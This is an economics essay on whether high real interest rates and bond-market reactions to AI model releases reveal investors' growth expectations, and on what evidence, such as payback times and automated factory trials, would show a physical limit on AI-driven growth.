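Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are high by recent standards. The ten-year real yield on US government bonds was 2.91% on December 2 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). In August, real yields in major economies were at their highest in more than a decade (Robertson, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, Reuters, 2026).

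The largest AI companies can still borrow as much as they seem to want. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, according to *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. The return on a new memory plant at current prices must also be far above the real interest rate of about 3%.

Analysts disagree about how much AI has contributed to the rise in yields. Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* attributes the rise to heavy borrowing by technology companies. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, finds that US data on saving and investment point overwhelmingly to the government's budget deficit. According to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent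 rise to AI, mostly because investors expect faster growth, and a larger share to inflation and deficits. But Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, finds that most of the rise in ten-year yields since February has been in real yields, which is hard to reconcile with the emphasis on inflation.

Some economists use real interest rates to judge whether investors expect explosive growth. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or expect AI to kill them, so either belief should raise real interest rates. Because real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low at the time, they concluded that either advanced AI was unlikely to arrive in the next 30–50 years or markets were badly wrong.

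The Ramsey rule can be used to estimate the size of the effect. With a θ of 1.5 and a ρ of 1%, a real yield of 2.91% corresponds to consumption growth of about 1.3% a year. If investors were certain that consumption would grow at this rate for five years and then at 30% a year, the ten-year yield would be about 22%. They clearly don't expect that. But if they thought it had a 10% chance, the yield would be only about 0.9 percentage points higher than if they ruled it out. A bond is most valuable to people in the futures where they stay relatively poor, so those futures largely determine its price. Today's yields therefore can't rule out that investors see a modest chance of explosive growth.

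Bond markets' reaction to AI news doesn't fit the theory well. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. In a simple version of the theory, the falls would imply that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year.

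Yields could also fall when investors expect faster growth. In Caleb Maresca's model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. Andrews and Farboodi's explanation is that AI makes the owners of risky assets richer, but the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to consume less. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, which draws on work with Howard Kung and James Paron, gives another reason, which is that faster growth improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer, so investors accept a lower yield.

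*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examines the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Estimates for the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but they fell by a total of 0.23–0.35 points in the days around AI news. News about government budgets explains at most about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

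Even if we could infer from bond yields how much growth investors expect, we couldn't infer why they expect it. Yields would be low whether investors doubted that AI could do most jobs or expected full automation but thought factories would be slow to build. Returns on real projects are more informative. The best comparison is between what a new factory earns and what its builder pays for capital, including equity, because the extra return that investors demand on shares rises from 6% to over 20% in Maresca's model.

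### Which explanations fit the evidence?

Weak demand can't explain the current shortages of turbines and memory, although it could end them. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) warns that AI hardware becomes obsolete quickly, so companies may not recover what they spend on it if revenue grows too slowly. A lack of finance has not stopped the largest companies from investing, though it may be stopping smaller ones. Regulation delays American fabs and grid connections, but it doesn't explain worldwide shortages well.

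Reluctant suppliers and ordinary building delays best fit the evidence for turbines and memory. A physical limit can't yet be ruled out, because memory prices have been rising this fast for less than a year and a new fab takes two to three years to build. Fabs started now should be open by about 2029. If manufacturers invest heavily and memory still costs three times as much then as in early 2026, a physical limit will look much more likely. If prices fall sharply once the fabs open, the shortage was temporary.

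For the economy as a whole, incomplete automation is enough to explain slow growth, because people still build and run the factories.

### Evidence that would help most

More detailed input-output tables could show whether the supply of chips would limit the growth of everything else. The tables would need separate entries for lithography machines, the mirrors and lasers used in them, memory, and chip packaging, measured in physical units where possible.

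Researchers could then calculate each industry's payback time, as Binder does in Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The economy can't grow faster than 1 divided by the longest of these times. Output couldn't grow by 30% a year if capital growth stayed below roughly 0.18 per year. To hold it that low, an essential industry would need a payback time of more than 5.6 years, or 3.2 years if its plants also took three years to build. Binder's present estimate for computing is ten days, so the estimate from the new tables would have to be about 200 times as long, or over 100 times with the three-year delay. Such a result would be strong evidence for a tight limit, provided the economy couldn't manage with older chips. A payback time of one year would be evidence against such a limit, because capital could grow by about 42% a year even with the three-year delay.

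Records of automated construction would be just as useful. Companies could have robots build the same solar farm, factory or fab many times, and publish how long each stage took and when they spent the money. If builders pay for everything at the start, a delay of about two years would keep capital growth below 0.18 when people reinvest half their output, and a delay of about six years would do so when they reinvest everything. If builders spread the spending evenly, a project would have to take nearly twice as long to have the same effect. A tight limit would become more likely if essential plants still took four years or more to build after dozens of repetitions, and much less likely if robots could finish them within a year.

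The most direct evidence would come from a trial in which a group of factories tried to copy its own equipment. The group might include a foundry, a machine shop and an electronics plant. Researchers would record what the factories made, how long this took and what they had to buy. The trial could start before capable robots are available, because people could do the robots' work while researchers measured how long the machines needed.

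At a growth rate of 0.18 per year, capital doubles in just under four years. A tight limit would be more likely if the factories and their suppliers needed longer than that to produce a complete second set of equipment, even with machines running day and night, and much less likely if they needed less than a year.

What the factories couldn't make would matter as much as the time. Suppose they made 95% of their equipment and bought the rest from suppliers who could expand by only 10% a year. In the long run the factories could grow by only 10% a year too, unless engineers found a way to do without those parts. Other factories could probably make enough of the missing 5% if it were ordinary motors and cables. The case for a tight limit would be much stronger if it were advanced chips and precision bearings that nobody could produce much faster.
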